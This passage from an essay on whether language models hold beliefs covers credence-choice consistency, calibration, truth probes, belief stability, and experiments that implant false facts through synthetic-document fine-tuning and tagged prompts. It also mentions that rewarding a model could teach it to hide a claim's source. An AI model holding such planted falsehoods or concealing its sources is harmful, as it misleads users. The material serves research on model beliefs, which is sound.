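The studies also count different things as consistent. Suppose a model accepts a 2:1 bet only if its credence is above 0.6, although accepting is worthwhile above 1/3. Smolin and Wilder's main analysis estimates a separate threshold for each prompt, so this model would count as perfectly predictable. A comparison with the best possible bet would count every refusal between 1/3 and 0.6 as a mismatch. Smolin and Wilder found such displaced thresholds in weaker models, which often required a higher probability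 when the prompt described the decision as a bet. This effect was largely absent in the strongest models. A regular but displaced threshold is good evidence that a credence guides a choice. It is a failure only if we also want the model to follow instructions about risk.

Pal and colleagues found that consistency depends on how they measure confidence. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the average was 0.61 for repeated sampling, 0.47 for token probabilities and 0.36 for stated probabilities. The averages aren't directly comparable, because the researchers used sampling only in an experiment where a user disputed open models' answers, and stated probabilities only for bets and searches. They think faulty measures and fragile models probably both contribute to the mismatches, and they doubt that a model must have one fixed confidence behind all its decisions.

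The tasks also differ. Wang and colleagues asked models to judge their own answers, while Smolin and Wilder mostly asked about patients, players and experiments. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* reports that every model tested was overconfident about its own success, although most predicted success better than chance. Because the rule uses stated confidence, overconfidence alone could explain the results on penalties only if the credence behind a model's decision was higher than the confidence it stated. Wang and colleagues allow that a model's "true" probability may fit its decisions better than the stated one.

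A simpler explanation is that the models never adopted the penalties as their own values. Fine-tuning may have rewarded them so consistently for answering that a line in the prompt has little effect. If so, the experiment shows that the models fail to follow instructions, which is serious in a clinic but isn't evidence against belief. It isn't evidence for belief either, because if a model answers every question, its choices don't vary in a way that beliefs could explain.

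Together, the studies suggest that when the strongest models make simple decisions about an uncertain fact, their stated probabilities contain most of the information that guides their choices. The threshold at which they act is much less dependable, especially when they decide whether to withhold an answer.

### Beliefs that never reach action

The Zen monk had credences that never led him to do anything. A language model might also have beliefs that don't guide its actions, and this test would miss them. Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026) describe a possible example in *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*. They had four small models attempt arithmetic and factual questions ten times each without tools, and counted a tool as necessary if the model got a question wrong at least once. They then made a calculator or a search tool available. The models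 called a tool unnecessarily or failed to call a necessary one on 27% to 54% of the arithmetic questions and 31% to 42% of the factual ones.

The researchers also trained one probe to detect from the activations whether the model needed the tool, and another to detect whether it was about to use it. In the late layers just before the model began its reply, the two probes used almost perpendicular directions, so a change along one would have had little effect on the other. In the two models they traced in detail, most mismatches occurred when the first probe correctly detected whether the tool was needed but the model acted otherwise. When the researchers used this probe's output to control whether the model used the tool, mismatches fell by 35% to 77%.

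Cheng and colleagues call this a gap between knowing and doing. But the first probe may have picked up the form of the question rather than the model's knowledge of its own limits. Harder arithmetic questions are usually longer and contain larger numbers, so a probe can predict failure from these features alone. The probe worked less well on the factual questions, whose wording gives few clues about difficulty. Some mismatches may also reflect preferences. A model can reasonably skip the calculator on a question it gets right nine times out of ten, or use it on easy sums if it has a strong preference for avoiding mistakes. Easy sums on which Qwen3-8B used the calculator made up 38% of the arithmetic questions.

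Even if the probe did find a representation of the need for a tool, dispositionalists would call it a belief only if it affected something else the model did. Representationalists could accept it as a belief if it was available for planning. The experiment covers only one kind of action, so we don't know whether either condition is met. For example, the same state might affect what the model writes if someone asks whether it can manage without a calculator. A state's failure to guide action in one task is therefore weak evidence that it isn't a belief, though we would have little reason to call it one if it had no effect in any task we could think of.

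### Guides to action that are not beliefs

Many states, such as caution, guide action without being beliefs. A change in caution could explain why Gemma abstained more or less often under Kumaran and colleagues' intervention. We could distinguish caution from credence by offering the model bets on both sides. If an intervention raises a model's credence in kidney disease from 0.3 to 0.8, the model should start accepting even-odds bets that the patient has the disease and stop accepting even-odds bets that the patient doesn't. If the intervention only makes the model bolder, the model should accept more bets of both kinds. Boldness would also affect the model's bets on unrelated patients, while the change in credence shouldn't.

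This test wouldn't always distinguish belief from supposition. If a prompt asks the model to assume, for a training exercise, that the patient has kidney disease, the model may order the right tests, take the right bets and refuse the opposite ones, just as it would if it believed the patient was ill. The difference appears only when the exercise ends or when there is evidence that the patient is healthy.

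## Accuracy and calibration as tests of belief

Yamin and colleagues' test doesn't check whether stated probabilities are on the right scale. We can check this by comparing the probabilities with outcomes. If a model gives each patient in a group a 30% chance of disease and 60% of them turn out to be ill, the 30% is too low. But we can't tell from this comparison whether the model misreported its credence or was mistaken.

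A credence is accurate to the extent that it is close to the truth. Credences are calibrated if they match frequencies, so that about 70% of the claims given 70% are true. They discriminate well if true claims get higher credences than false ones. A common measure of discrimination is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen true claim has a higher credence than a randomly chosen false one, with ties counting as half. The AUROC is 1 if every true claim has a higher credence than every false one, 0 if every false claim has a higher credence than every true one, and 0.5 for guessing.

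### Rewarding an honest report

The Brier score of a 0.7 forecast for rain is (1 − 0.7)² = 0.09 if it rains and 0.7² = 0.49 if it doesn't, and lower is better. Someone whose credence in rain is 0.7 expects this forecast to score 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. If they exaggerate and say 0.9, they expect 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25. In general, someone with credence *p* who reports *x* expects a score of

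p(1 − x)² + (1 − p)x² = p(1 − p) + (x − p)²

The report affects only the last term, which is zero when *x* equals *p* and positive otherwise. The Brier score is therefore strictly proper, meaning that people get the best expected score only by reporting their actual credence. Herrmann and Levinstein describe paying people $1 minus their score. The forecast of 0.7 then earns 91 cents if it rains and 51 cents if it doesn't. This works for people who care only about their average earnings, but a cautious person may move their report towards 0.5, which pays 75 cents either way.

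A score is much less certain to give a language model a reason to be honest, because the payment has the same problems as the winnings from a bet. Yamin and colleagues also doubt that a simulated reward would be credible.

Developers can instead build the score into training. *Confident at the moment of action* (Joshi, 2026) describes one such method, ConfTuner, which fine-tunes models with a penalty based on the Brier score. The penalty works whether or not the model has desires, and it should make the model's stated confidence levels more accurate. But the penalty depends only on the stated confidence and the outcome, so a network could learn to state accurate confidence levels that play no part in its other decisions. Other training can make stated confidence less accurate. Joshi cites Leng and colleagues, who found that the automated raters used in fine-tuning favour confident statements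 regardless of answer quality.

### Calibration without much knowledge

Suppose it rains on 30 of 100 days. The morning is dark on 40 of the 100 days, and it rains on 24 of those 40 and on 6 of the other 60. Three people forecast the rain each morning.

| Forecaster | Dark mornings | Other mornings | AUROC | Average Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ivo | 30% | 30% | 0.50 | 0.21 |
| Kate | 60% | 10% | 0.79 | 0.15 |
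| Paul | 90% | 40% | 0.79 | 0.24 |

Ivo always reports the base rate, the overall frequency of rain. He is perfectly calibrated, but his forecasts don't help anyone decide when to carry an umbrella. Kate is also perfectly calibrated, and she discriminates between wet and dry days. Paul discriminates exactly as well as Kate does, but he is so badly calibrated that his Brier score is worse than Ivo's.

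The Brier score combines the two properties. To compute it, we start from Ivo's 0.21 and subtract the variance of the rain frequencies that go with each forecast. This variance is 0.06 for both Kate and Paul, because they separate the days in the same way. We then add the average squared gap between forecast and frequency, which is 0 for Kate and 0.09 for Paul.

We can easily turn Paul's forecasts into Kate's by reading his 90% as 60% and his 40% as 10%. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) proves that, in general, replacing each reported probability with the frequency of the outcome given that report produces calibrated probabilities. This correction separates the information in someone's judgements from the way they use the probability scale.

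### Calibration and coherence are independent

Vera has credence 0.8 in each of five propositions: that it will rain tomorrow, that it won't, and three others that all happen to be true. Exactly one of the first two is true, so four of the five are true whatever the weather, and Vera is perfectly calibrated. She is also incoherent, since her credences in rain and no rain sum to 1.6.

Making Vera coherent would make her less well calibrated. If she lowers her credences in rain and no rain to 0.5 each, her total squared error falls from 0.80 to 0.62, an improvement that accuracy dominance guarantees. But the three propositions she still gives 0.8 are all true, so that credence no longer matches the proportion that are true.

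Coherence doesn't guarantee calibration either. Hugo is certain that the home team will win, so he has credence 1 in a win and 0 in a draw or a loss. The match ends in a draw. His credences obey every axiom, but he was certain of a win that didn't happen.

*The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (Dawid, 1982) proves that a coherent forecaster must nevertheless expect to be calibrated. Suppose someone forecasts the chance of rain tomorrow every day, knowing what happened on all the days before. We pick out an infinite series of days by any rule that uses only what the forecaster knew when making each forecast, such as taking the days with a forecast close to 30% or the days that follow rain. If the forecaster is coherent, they must give probability 1 to the claim that, in the long run, the frequency of rain on those days will match the average forecast for them.

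The proof uses the difference between each outcome (1 for rain, 0 for none) and its forecast. By the forecaster's own credences, this difference has an expected value of 0 every day, whatever happened earlier. We divide the difference on the *n*th selected day by *n* and keep a running total. The variance of one difference is at most 1/4, so the variance of the total never exceeds 1/4 × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …) = π²/24, or about 0.41. A total with these properties approaches a limit with probability 1, which is possible only if the average difference shrinks to 0.

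The theorem is about what the forecaster expects, not what the weather will be. In a comment published with the paper, the statistician Joseph Kadane describes a person who is sure that it will rain on every odd-numbered day and on no even-numbered day. This person is coherent and expects to be perfectly calibrated, but will probably be proved wrong within days.

Dawid found the result troubling. Suppose it has rained on only 20% of the many days to which a forecaster gave a 30% chance of rain. Switching to 20% seems sensible, but on Dawid's account it is incoherent, because the forecaster already knew this record when arriving at the latest 30%. Real forecasters are often miscalibrated, and it seems unreasonable to require them to give miscalibration a probability of 0. Kadane was less worried, because a coherent forecaster has in effect decided in advance how to respond to every possible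 record, and no finite record contradicts a claim about the infinite long run. Dawid thought that only credences that could never be miscalibrated would remove the conflict, and Oakes (1985) showed that no such credences exist.

Kadane and Lichtenstein (1982) point out in *A Subjectivist View of Calibration* that the theorem also depends on feedback. Suppose you know that a coin lands heads either 90% or 10% of the time, and you think both equally likely. If someone asks you in advance for the probability of heads on each of the next hundred tosses, you should say 50% every time, although you are almost certain that the frequency of heads won't be near 50%. A language model that answers each question in a separate session doesn't learn any of the outcomes either, so even a perfectly coherent model might expect its answers to be miscalibrated.

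### Whether beliefs have to be accurate

Herrmann and Levinstein make accuracy a standard for beliefs in language models because they want beliefs to explain what the models can do. If the "beliefs" we decoded about cities were mostly false while the model's answers about cities were mostly right, those beliefs couldn't explain the answers. The principle of charity also supports this standard, although under it we need only assume that a speaker is mostly right about simple matters, such as whether there are chairs in the room, and not about quantum computing.

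In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) show one way tracking truth can help a network predict text. They trained a very small network on data in which true statements tended to appear with other true statements, and false ones with other false ones. The network first memorised individual facts. Much later it learned to separate true statements from false ones, which improved its predictions because a passage that contains one false claim is likely to contain another. Experiments on ordinary pre-trained models supported this account.

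The obvious objection to requiring accuracy is that beliefs can be false. Herrmann and Levinstein accept that we could deceive a model completely, like Descartes's demon, because we control its training data. A model trained on a library in which every book put Riga in Estonia would have good reason to put it there too. We could instead require beliefs to be reasonable given the evidence, which is closer to Lewis's version of charity. Herrmann and Levinstein find this position tenable but prefer accuracy, because it is easier to check and because true beliefs explain success better than beliefs that are only reasonable. These are good reasons to use accuracy when looking for a way to decode beliefs, but they don't show that a false belief is any less of a belief. Herrmann and Levinstein also hope that a decoder tested on true beliefs can be used to find false ones.

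A second objection is that calibration may be due to something outside the model. Suppose the clinic's software intercepts the model's stated probabilities and corrects them as we corrected Paul's, so that the doctor sees 60% whenever the model writes 90%. The displayed numbers are calibrated, but they aren't the model's credences, because the model never processes them and none of its decisions depend on them. In the diagnostic experiments, recalibrating stated probabilities didn't make them capture all the information behind a model's choices. We could require that the model use the calibrated number, but then its use of the number would be what distinguishes a belief from a corrected display. Paul, meanwhile, may sincerely believe his 90% even though it is poorly calibrated.

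### Truth probes and the word "not"

Azaria and Mitchell's probes failed on negated sentences, which shows that accuracy alone can mislead. Levinstein and Herrmann used the same method on LLaMA 30b, testing each probe on a subject missing from its training data, and the probes classified 81% to 83% of statements about science correctly. When Levinstein and Herrmann negated the statements, as in "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", accuracy fell to between 37% and 41%. That is worse than guessing, though better than the roughly 18% we would expect if negation had no effect on the probes' outputs. After they added the original scientific statements and 550 labelled negations about companies to the training data, accuracy on the negated scientific statements rose only to between 53% and 60%. The probes had probably learned a feature that accompanies truth in simple affirmative sentences.

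Later probes do much better. *Truth is Universal* (Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler, 2024) introduced a classifier designed to handle negation, which separated simple true and false statements with 94% accuracy. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) argues that whether a probe handles negation depends more on the language model than on the probe.

A probe's accuracy also depends on which layer it is trained on. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained probes on sentences such as "The city of Paris is in France" at every layer of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. In layers 4 to 10, the probes were almost perfect on such sentences but had an AUROC of about 0 on negated ones, which means they scored false negations above true ones almost every time. We would expect this from a probe that detected only whether the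 city and the country belong together. In the middle layers, the same kind of probe worked for both.

These probes still fail on statements that require several steps to check. Poulis and colleagues used statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by five cities. A probe trained on lists of two cities had an AUROC of only 0.57 on these, compared with 0.82 for a probe trained on lists of five. Probes trained on sums with two operations also did poorly on sums with three. A probe can therefore be very accurate on simple facts but a poor measure of whether the model believes a complicated claim.

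Even a perfectly accurate probe may read information that the model doesn't use. *Represented but misread* (2026) tested models on negated statements about geography after pre-training but before any fine-tuning. In two of them, OLMo 2 7B and Apertus 1.5 8B, a probe could separate every true statement from every false one. But OLMo made little use of this information in its answers, and Apertus tended to judge true statements false and false ones true. Fine-tuning corrected both models' answers, while the probes stayed as accurate as before. Before fine-tuning, then, the information was in the activations but didn't work as a belief about geography should, at least when the models answered questions.

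### Confidence that predicts commitment

People usually read a model's stated confidence as the probability that its answer is right. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, June 2026) tested this reading on eight models. Each model answered a question and rated its confidence, without knowing what would come next. It then saw its answer again and chose either to commit to it, which meant showing it to a fictitious user, or to say "I don't know".

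Stated confidence predicted this choice better than it predicted whether the answer was right. Across 46 combinations of model, question set, prompt and rating scale, its AUROC was on average 0.16 higher for commitment than for correctness. Confidence calculated from token probabilities predicted both about equally well. In the four models that answered without written reasoning, stated confidence was only slightly better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones, with AUROCs from 0.51 to 0.68, compared with 0.62 to 0.80 for token probabilities.

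This pattern could arise even if stated confidence were only an estimate of correctness. If a model commits whenever its confidence is above 70%, its confidence predicts its choices perfectly, but how well it predicts correctness depends on how accurate the estimate is. To rule this out, Kumaran removed the part of stated confidence that token probabilities could predict. In the same four models, the remainder still predicted commitment (median AUROC 0.64) but not correctness (0.49). Kumaran concludes that stated confidence includes a readiness to commit that is separate from any estimate of correctness.

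I doubt the analysis shows this. Suppose a model's credence combines its evidence with some error, and the model both reports this credence and acts on it. Subtracting the evidence leaves the error, which will predict what the model does but not what is true. In a few cases the remainder was even slightly higher for wrong answers than for right ones. Random error wouldn't do that, but a systematic mistake could, such as too much trust in answers that sound familiar.

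The activations of Gemma 4 31B fit either account. Just after the model answered, and before it saw the choice to commit or abstain, a probe could predict whether it would commit with an AUROC of 0.94. Another probe could predict whether the answer was right with an AUROC of only 0.66. Kumaran took the direction associated with stated confidence and removed the part it shared with token-based confidence. Pushing the activations towards low confidence along the remaining direction made the model abstain more often.

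The study gives us good reason not to treat a stated 80% as an 80% chance that the answer is right, but the 80% could still be a credence. Kumaran agrees that an estimate can count as confidence without being accurate. Ramsey ties the degree of a belief to action, so on his view a sincere report should track readiness to commit to an answer. However, that readiness may also reflect caution or a tendency to please the user, and we would need to separate these from the model's opinion of its answer before reading the number as a credence.

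### Confident captures in a game with a hidden piece

In August 2026, Joshi reported an experiment with a chess variant in which players can secretly transfer the king's royal status to another piece. Capturing the opponent's royal piece wins the game. On each turn, the model chose a move and gave probabilities for where the opponent's royal piece was. The software recorded the true location, so Joshi could score every probability afterwards.

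In 80 games, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite captured 62 pieces that it had rated at least 50% likely to be royal. A calibrated player would have been right about at least 31 of them, but the model was right about one. In the first of two batches of games, its average Brier score for captures was 0.1445. Dividing the probability equally among the opponent's remaining pieces would have scored 0.0203. The confident captures accounted for 99% of the difference. Other models did better in much smaller samples, from 2 right out of 14 for GPT-5 mini to 4 out of 8 for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

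Joshi warns that captured pieces are an unusual sample, because a piece that is easy to capture is less likely to be royal. This makes the comparison with equal probabilities rough, but it doesn't excuse the model's forecasts. Dawid's theorem lets us select forecasts by any rule based on what the forecaster knew at the time, and a player who captures a piece learns at once whether it was royal. A coherent player would therefore expect to be calibrated about captures too, after allowing for how seldom exposed pieces are royal. The difficulty of the task doesn't excuse the forecasts either, because no method that Joshi tried could reliably beat equal probabilities once the rules no longer determined the location, and a sensible player would therefore have spread its credence widely.

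It is harder to say whether the model believed its numbers. Someone who wants to win and thinks a piece is probably royal should capture it, so the 62 captures are what we would expect from sincere but false beliefs. But overall, the model's captures had little to do with its stated probabilities. Before 91 of its captures, it had named at least two squares where the royal piece might be. It captured on one of those squares only 24 times (26%), about as often as we would expect by chance. In one game it gave 70% to one square and 20% to another, then captured a piece on a third square for ordinary tactical reasons and won because that piece was royal.

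The experiment matters for automated systems that act without human approval whenever their stated confidence is high enough. Whether or not the model was sincere, a system with a 50% threshold would have allowed all 62 captures, 61 of which were based on a mistaken view of where the royal piece was.

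## Stability under changed circumstances as a test of belief

Accuracy and calibration describe the answers a model gives on a single occasion. The clinic's model could state exactly the right probability of kidney disease and then state a different one when the doctor rephrases the question. Beliefs usually last longer than that, as Kai's belief about snails did. Researchers use "stability" for several kinds of persistence, and a model can have one kind without the others:

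- Stability under rewording: the model gives the same answer when the doctor asks about the same proposition in other words.
- Stability under pressure: the model keeps its answer when the doctor says "Are you sure?" or insists that it is wrong, without giving a reason.
- Stability under supposition: the model's credence in the proposition stays high when we suppose that some other proposition is true, such as that the patient also has diabetes.

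A coherent believer has no reason to change its answer when only the wording changes, so the drop from 0.90 to 0.75 in the *Fight Club* example was a fault. But a change is often correct when we ask the believer to suppose something new. If we suppose that the laboratory mixed up the blood samples, the credence that this patient is ill should fall.

Stability under pressure is harder to judge because an objection can be evidence. Suppose the model has credence 0.9 in its diagnosis, and the doctor objects to 80% of wrong diagnoses but only 20% of right ones. Her objection divides the odds in favour of the diagnosis by four, from 9:1 to 9:4, so the credence should fall to about 0.69. If she objects equally often to right and wrong diagnoses, the credence should stay at 0.9. Repeating the objection should not change the credence further unless she has looked at the patient again.

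### Stubbornness and pliability

A belief should also give way to good evidence against it. Combining this demand with resistance to pressure gives four cases.

| | Yields to good evidence | Ignores good evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Resists mere pressure | A careful doctor, who changes a diagnosis after a new blood test but not after a complaint | A recorded announcement, which repeats the platform number whatever happens |
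| Gives way to mere pressure | An echo, which agrees with whoever spoke last | A flatterer, who drops a diagnosis when the boss frowns but not when the blood test contradicts it |

A test of belief should check both whether a system keeps its answer under pressure and whether it changes its answer in response to evidence. If we checked only the first, a system that always repeats the same answer would pass, and if we checked only the second, so would one that agrees with whatever it is told. Failing to respond to evidence doesn't rule out belief, since people hold on to some beliefs against all the evidence. But if a system only ever repeats a fixed answer or agrees with whatever it is told, we have little reason to attribute beliefs to it.

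### Leitgeb's stability theory

The philosopher Hannes Leitgeb uses stability under supposition to say when full belief is rational. As the lottery showed, the Lockean thesis can lead to inconsistent beliefs. *Stability and Scepticism in the Modelling of Doxastic States* describes a second serious drawback, that a person could believe two propositions without believing their conjunction. Leitgeb (2014), in *The Stability Theory of Belief*, also requires a believed proposition to stay probable given anything the person doesn't disbelieve.

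*A Joint Theory of Belief and Probability* makes this precise. All of a person's beliefs follow from one strongest believed proposition, X. With a threshold *r*, X is stable if

Cr(X given Y) > r

for every proposition Y that is compatible with X and has a credence above 0. To disbelieve something is to believe its negation, so the propositions compatible with X are exactly the ones the person doesn't disbelieve.

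Suppose an inspector is investigating two anonymous letters, each written by one member of the household, and has these credences about the authors:

| Suspect | First letter | Second letter |
|---|---|---|
| Butler | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Gardener | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| Maid | 0 | 0.15 |
| Cook | 0.20 | 0.20 |

The inspector's credence that the cook is innocent is 0.8 for both letters. For the first letter, the most damaging supposition compatible with innocence is that either the gardener or the cook wrote it. Under that supposition, the credence falls to 0.30/0.50 = 0.6, still above 1/2. For the second letter, it falls to 0.15/0.35, or about 0.43, under the same supposition. With a threshold of 1/2, the inspector may therefore believe in the cook's innocence for the first letter but not for the second.

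In general, the worst supposition keeps every atom in which the proposition is false and only the least probable atom in which it is true. An uncertain proposition is therefore stable at a threshold of 1/2 exactly when each atom in which it is true is more probable than all the atoms in which it is false put together. This solves the lottery problem. If we suppose that either ticket 1 or ticket 2 wins, the credence that ticket 1 will lose is only 1/2, so under this theory no one can believe that a particular ticket in a fair lottery will lose.

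The result depends on how finely we divide the possibilities. Suppose the inspector wonders whether the gardener would have written the first letter in the morning or in the afternoon, and gives each possibility 0.15. The credence in the cook's innocence is still 0.8, but it falls to 0.43 given that the author was either the cook or the gardener writing in the morning. The inspector must then give up the belief that the cook is innocent, just because the gardener's possible writing times were considered separately. With a language model, we would have to choose the division ourselves.

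Stability also doesn't make a belief reasonable. The forecaster who is certain that every stock will rise by 150% has a perfectly stable belief, because their credence in it stays at 1 when they suppose anything else to which they give positive credence.

### A graded measure for language models

In September 2026, Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, turned Leitgeb's condition into a score. They imagine a model that gives similar support to "Paris is in France" and "Oslo is in Norway", but also finds it plausible that Oslo is in Sweden. The two claims look equally strong in isolation, but only the one about Oslo has a rival that the model hasn't ruled out. For a believed statement P, they define graded stability as

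γ(P) = (number of statements *x* with Pr(P | x) > t) / (number of statements *x*)

Here *x* ranges over all the statements in the test, other than P, that the model doesn't disbelieve, and *t* is the threshold for belief. If there are 200 such statements and the model still believes P when it supposes each of 170 of them in turn, the belief's score is 0.85. Leitgeb's condition would require a score of 1.

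They identified beliefs using Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad's three-way probe. They counted a statement as believed if the probe classified it as true, disbelieved if false, and undecided if neither. They set the threshold at the lowest probability of "true" among the believed statements, which can be as low as about 1/3. For the conditional probabilities, they gave the model sentences of the form "Given x, P" and trained a probe to classify them. They tested 12 models with 3 to 72 billion parameters on statements about the locations of cities, the uses of medicines and the definitions of words.

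For the typical model, a statement's probability in isolation predicted only 46% of the variation in its stability for cities, 39% for medicines and 47% for definitions. Statements that were unexpectedly stable or fragile in one model tended to be so in others, though some of the remaining variation could be noise. After Dies and colleagues removed the variation that probability predicted, 99.0% of the correlations between pairs of models were positive, but they were modest, with medians from 0.23 to 0.31. They acknowledge that features of the sentences or of the probing method could also produce this agreement.

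They also checked whether the probabilities of P, *x* and "Given x, P" were coherent, using rules for three truth values. In every test, at most 0.21% of the combinations obeyed these rules exactly. But the typical adjustment needed to make the probabilities coherent was small, at 0.015 per probability for cities, 0.052 for medicines and 0.062 for definitions.

The score differs from ordinary conditional probability because, under these rules, "Given *x*, P" is true only if P is true and *x* is not false. Suppose a model gives P a probability of 0.6 and gives an unrelated *x* a 30% chance of being false. Supposing *x* should leave the probability of P at 0.6, but the probability that "Given *x*, P" is true is 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42. With a threshold of 0.5, the belief would fail because the model doubts an irrelevant statement. Dies and colleagues also tried a version that corrects for this by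 dividing by the probability that the conditional is either true or false. It ranked statements similarly but gave scores much closer to 1.

Most of the suppositions in the test also seem irrelevant. A statement about Surat has no bearing on where Oslo is. If "Oslo is in Sweden" were the only one of a thousand suppositions that undermined the claim that Oslo is in Norway, that claim would score 0.999. The average scores of typical models were far lower, at 0.88 for cities, 0.71 for medicines and 0.74 for definitions. The score therefore probably reflects how much unrelated text disturbs the probe's reading, which is closer to stability under rewording than to Leitgeb's condition.

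The stability score still had some connection with behaviour. Dies and colleagues paired believed statements that had similar probabilities but different stability scores. A model judged each statement true or false, and a user then disagreed three times. After each challenge, the researchers measured how far the probability of the model's original answer had moved. The less stable statements moved more on average in 30 of the 36 combinations of model and subject. The differences were small, with medians between 0.011 and 0.026 per challenge, and only 11 of the 36 were clearly above zero, while one was clearly below. The measure also counts a rise in confidence as movement, so it doesn't show which answers the models abandoned.

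Dies and colleagues describe the probe's readings as estimates of a model's support for a statement, not direct observations of a single underlying credence. They also point out that an error that resists all counterevidence would be very stable but not reliable.

### Implanting false facts

Researchers can also change what a model seems to believe and see how far the change extends. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) did this with false claims in *Believe It or Not*. They tested whether a model used a claim in related tasks (generality), whether it kept the claim under scrutiny and challenge (robustness), and whether its activations represented the claim in the same way as known truths. They chose 24 claims at four levels of plausibility, based partly on whether the events fell before or after the model's knowledge cutoff, the date its training data end.

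| Kind of claim | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Egregious | 9 | Gravity follows an inverse-cube law |
| Subtle | 5 | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane |
| Event before the cutoff | 5 | Kansas voters removed abortion rights from the state constitution in August 2022 |
| Event after the cutoff | 5 | The Syrian government crushed the uprising of December 2024 |

The main experiments used Llama 3.3 70B and compared three ways of implanting a claim. For prompting, the researchers had Claude write 20 persuasive sets of instructions and used the most effective one. For direct editing, they used AlphaEdit, which alters the parameters in which a network appears to store an association. For fine-tuning, they used 40,000 synthetic documents that treat the claim as true, such as news articles and textbook passages, mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages.

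Prompting and document training both did well on generality. For the false claim that bakers should bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F, the tasks included writing code for a smart oven and estimating bakeries' maintenance budgets, which depend on how long hot ovens last. Direct editing mostly failed, often implanting one consequence of a claim without the rest.

The two successful methods, prompting and document training, differed in robustness. The researchers told models they had just been fine-tuned on something false, asked them to find the errors in a text that supported the false claim, and had Claude argue against them over four turns. Prompted models often abandoned the claim, while document-trained models usually kept it unless it was egregious. Longer reasoning made little difference. In a separate test on Qwen3-32B, models changed sides partway through their reasoning in at most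 about 10% of cases.

Models usually began to side with a claim after training on between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, and egregious claims needed the greatest variety of documents. After training on 40,000 different documents, the model supported a false claim about programming comments in 80% of its answers. After the same amount of training on 2,000 repeated documents, it supported the claim in 50%.

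The comparison of activations gave a mixed result. Ordinary truth probes classified most claims implanted by prompting or document training as true, and the corresponding real facts as false. For a stricter test, Slocum and colleagues implanted 20 false and 20 true claims in a smaller model. They trained probes to tell true from false on these claims and 20 ordinary subjects, always leaving out the one being tested. The probes detected none of the false events after the cutoff and only two of the five before it, but they detected most of the other false claims. Detection doesn't prove that the model disbelieved a claim, because the probes seem to have relied partly on how normal the claim sounded, and the synthetic documents used more words of surprise than ordinary web pages do.

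The model trained on the inverse-cube law of gravity used it to solve physics problems. Under that law, doubling the distance between two bodies reduces the force to an eighth instead of a quarter. But when the researchers asked the same model to critique a text that stated the law, it could identify the law as false. The request was a hint that something in the text was wrong. However, the model trained on the Kansas claim received a similar request and only quibbled about a detail of the resulting abortion ban, then repeated that the amendment had passed. The gravity model seems to be a case of in-between belief, like the teacher whose remarks about girls and mathematics conflicted with her teaching.

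The implanted claims about the past and about nature were all false, so a model that resisted every challenge to them could be stubborn. Some challenges were weak, such as Claude's argument in one debate that a 52% to 48% vote was too narrow to have immediate legal effect. The Kansas model was right not to give way to that. But document-trained models also tended to keep a claim when the researchers pointed out facts that contradicted it, often responding with vague remarks about the need for nuance.

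Authoritative documents had much more effect. When a simulated web search returned a detailed account of the truth, document-trained models supported the implanted claim much less often. A model without this training also gave up true claims when the search returned a detailed false account, and for most kinds of claim it did so about as readily. In this respect, implanted claims resembled the model's other knowledge, but both were too easy to overturn. A model that drops a well-known fact because of one web page is closer to repeating what it reads than to weighing it against what it already knows.

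Document training may also generalise less well than these experiments suggest. *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* used synthetic documents about factory farming, the gig economy and medical overdiagnosis. Training on them changed the models' answers to directly related questions, but not their behaviour in related tasks. The documents aimed to change attitudes to contested subjects, and such attitudes may depend less on any one fact than a belief about oven temperature does.

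### False facts in the prompt

Slocum and colleagues conclude that prompting doesn't change a model's underlying beliefs. Sutradhar and Roger revisited this in November 2026 in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, mainly with Qwen3-8B. They placed a false claim between special tags in the prompt and counted how often the model acted on it without mentioning the prompt as its source. On simple questions, the original model did so only 9% of the time.

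Researchers fine-tuned a model on synthetic documents about many false claims, placing the relevant claim between tags before each document. The goal was for the model to accept any new claim placed between the tags. Its acceptance rate on claims it had never seen rose to 65% after training on 100 claims and 86% after training on 10,000. It was nearly as good at working out a claim's consequences and making rough estimates as models trained on documents about that one claim, except for events after the cutoff. It did worse when a user pushed back.

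Citing a source is compatible with belief, since someone who says "my doctor told me" normally believes the doctor. The 9% could therefore understate how often the original model accepted the claim. However, Sutradhar and Roger also used a Jacobian lens, a tool that translates activations into the words they make more likely. When the original model processed a tagged false claim, words such as "false" and "wrong" appeared much more than when the prompt contained no claim. In the trained model, they appeared no more than for true claims.

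This supports the earlier conclusion about ordinary prompting, although Slocum and colleagues' truth probes had classified many prompted claims as true. The two studies used different models, prompts and tools, and a probe might detect that a claim is true according to the prompt while the lens detects the model's doubts about it. But the new study changes the explanation, because it shows that a claim in the prompt can have many of the effects of a belief if training has taught the model to treat such claims as knowledge. Being in the prompt therefore doesn't itself prevent a claim from having these effects. If beliefs belong to instances, the fact that the effects disappear with the prompt doesn't count against calling the claim a belief either.

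The result doesn't yet hold for every model. After training on up to 4,000 claims, Qwen3.6-27B acted on about 90% of tagged claims, but in at most 20% of cases it did so without citing the prompt. Sutradhar and Roger also rewarded Qwen3-8B directly for using a claim without mentioning its source. This improved the model's scores, but they warn that it could have taught the model to hide the source without changing what it believed.

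### Habit and belief

A disposition to answer can be stable without being a belief. A shop assistant who says "have a nice day" to every customer, whatever mood the assistant is in and whatever the customer has just said, need not believe anything about the day. Similarly, training on 40,000 documents might give a model the habit of writing "450°F" whenever cakes come up.

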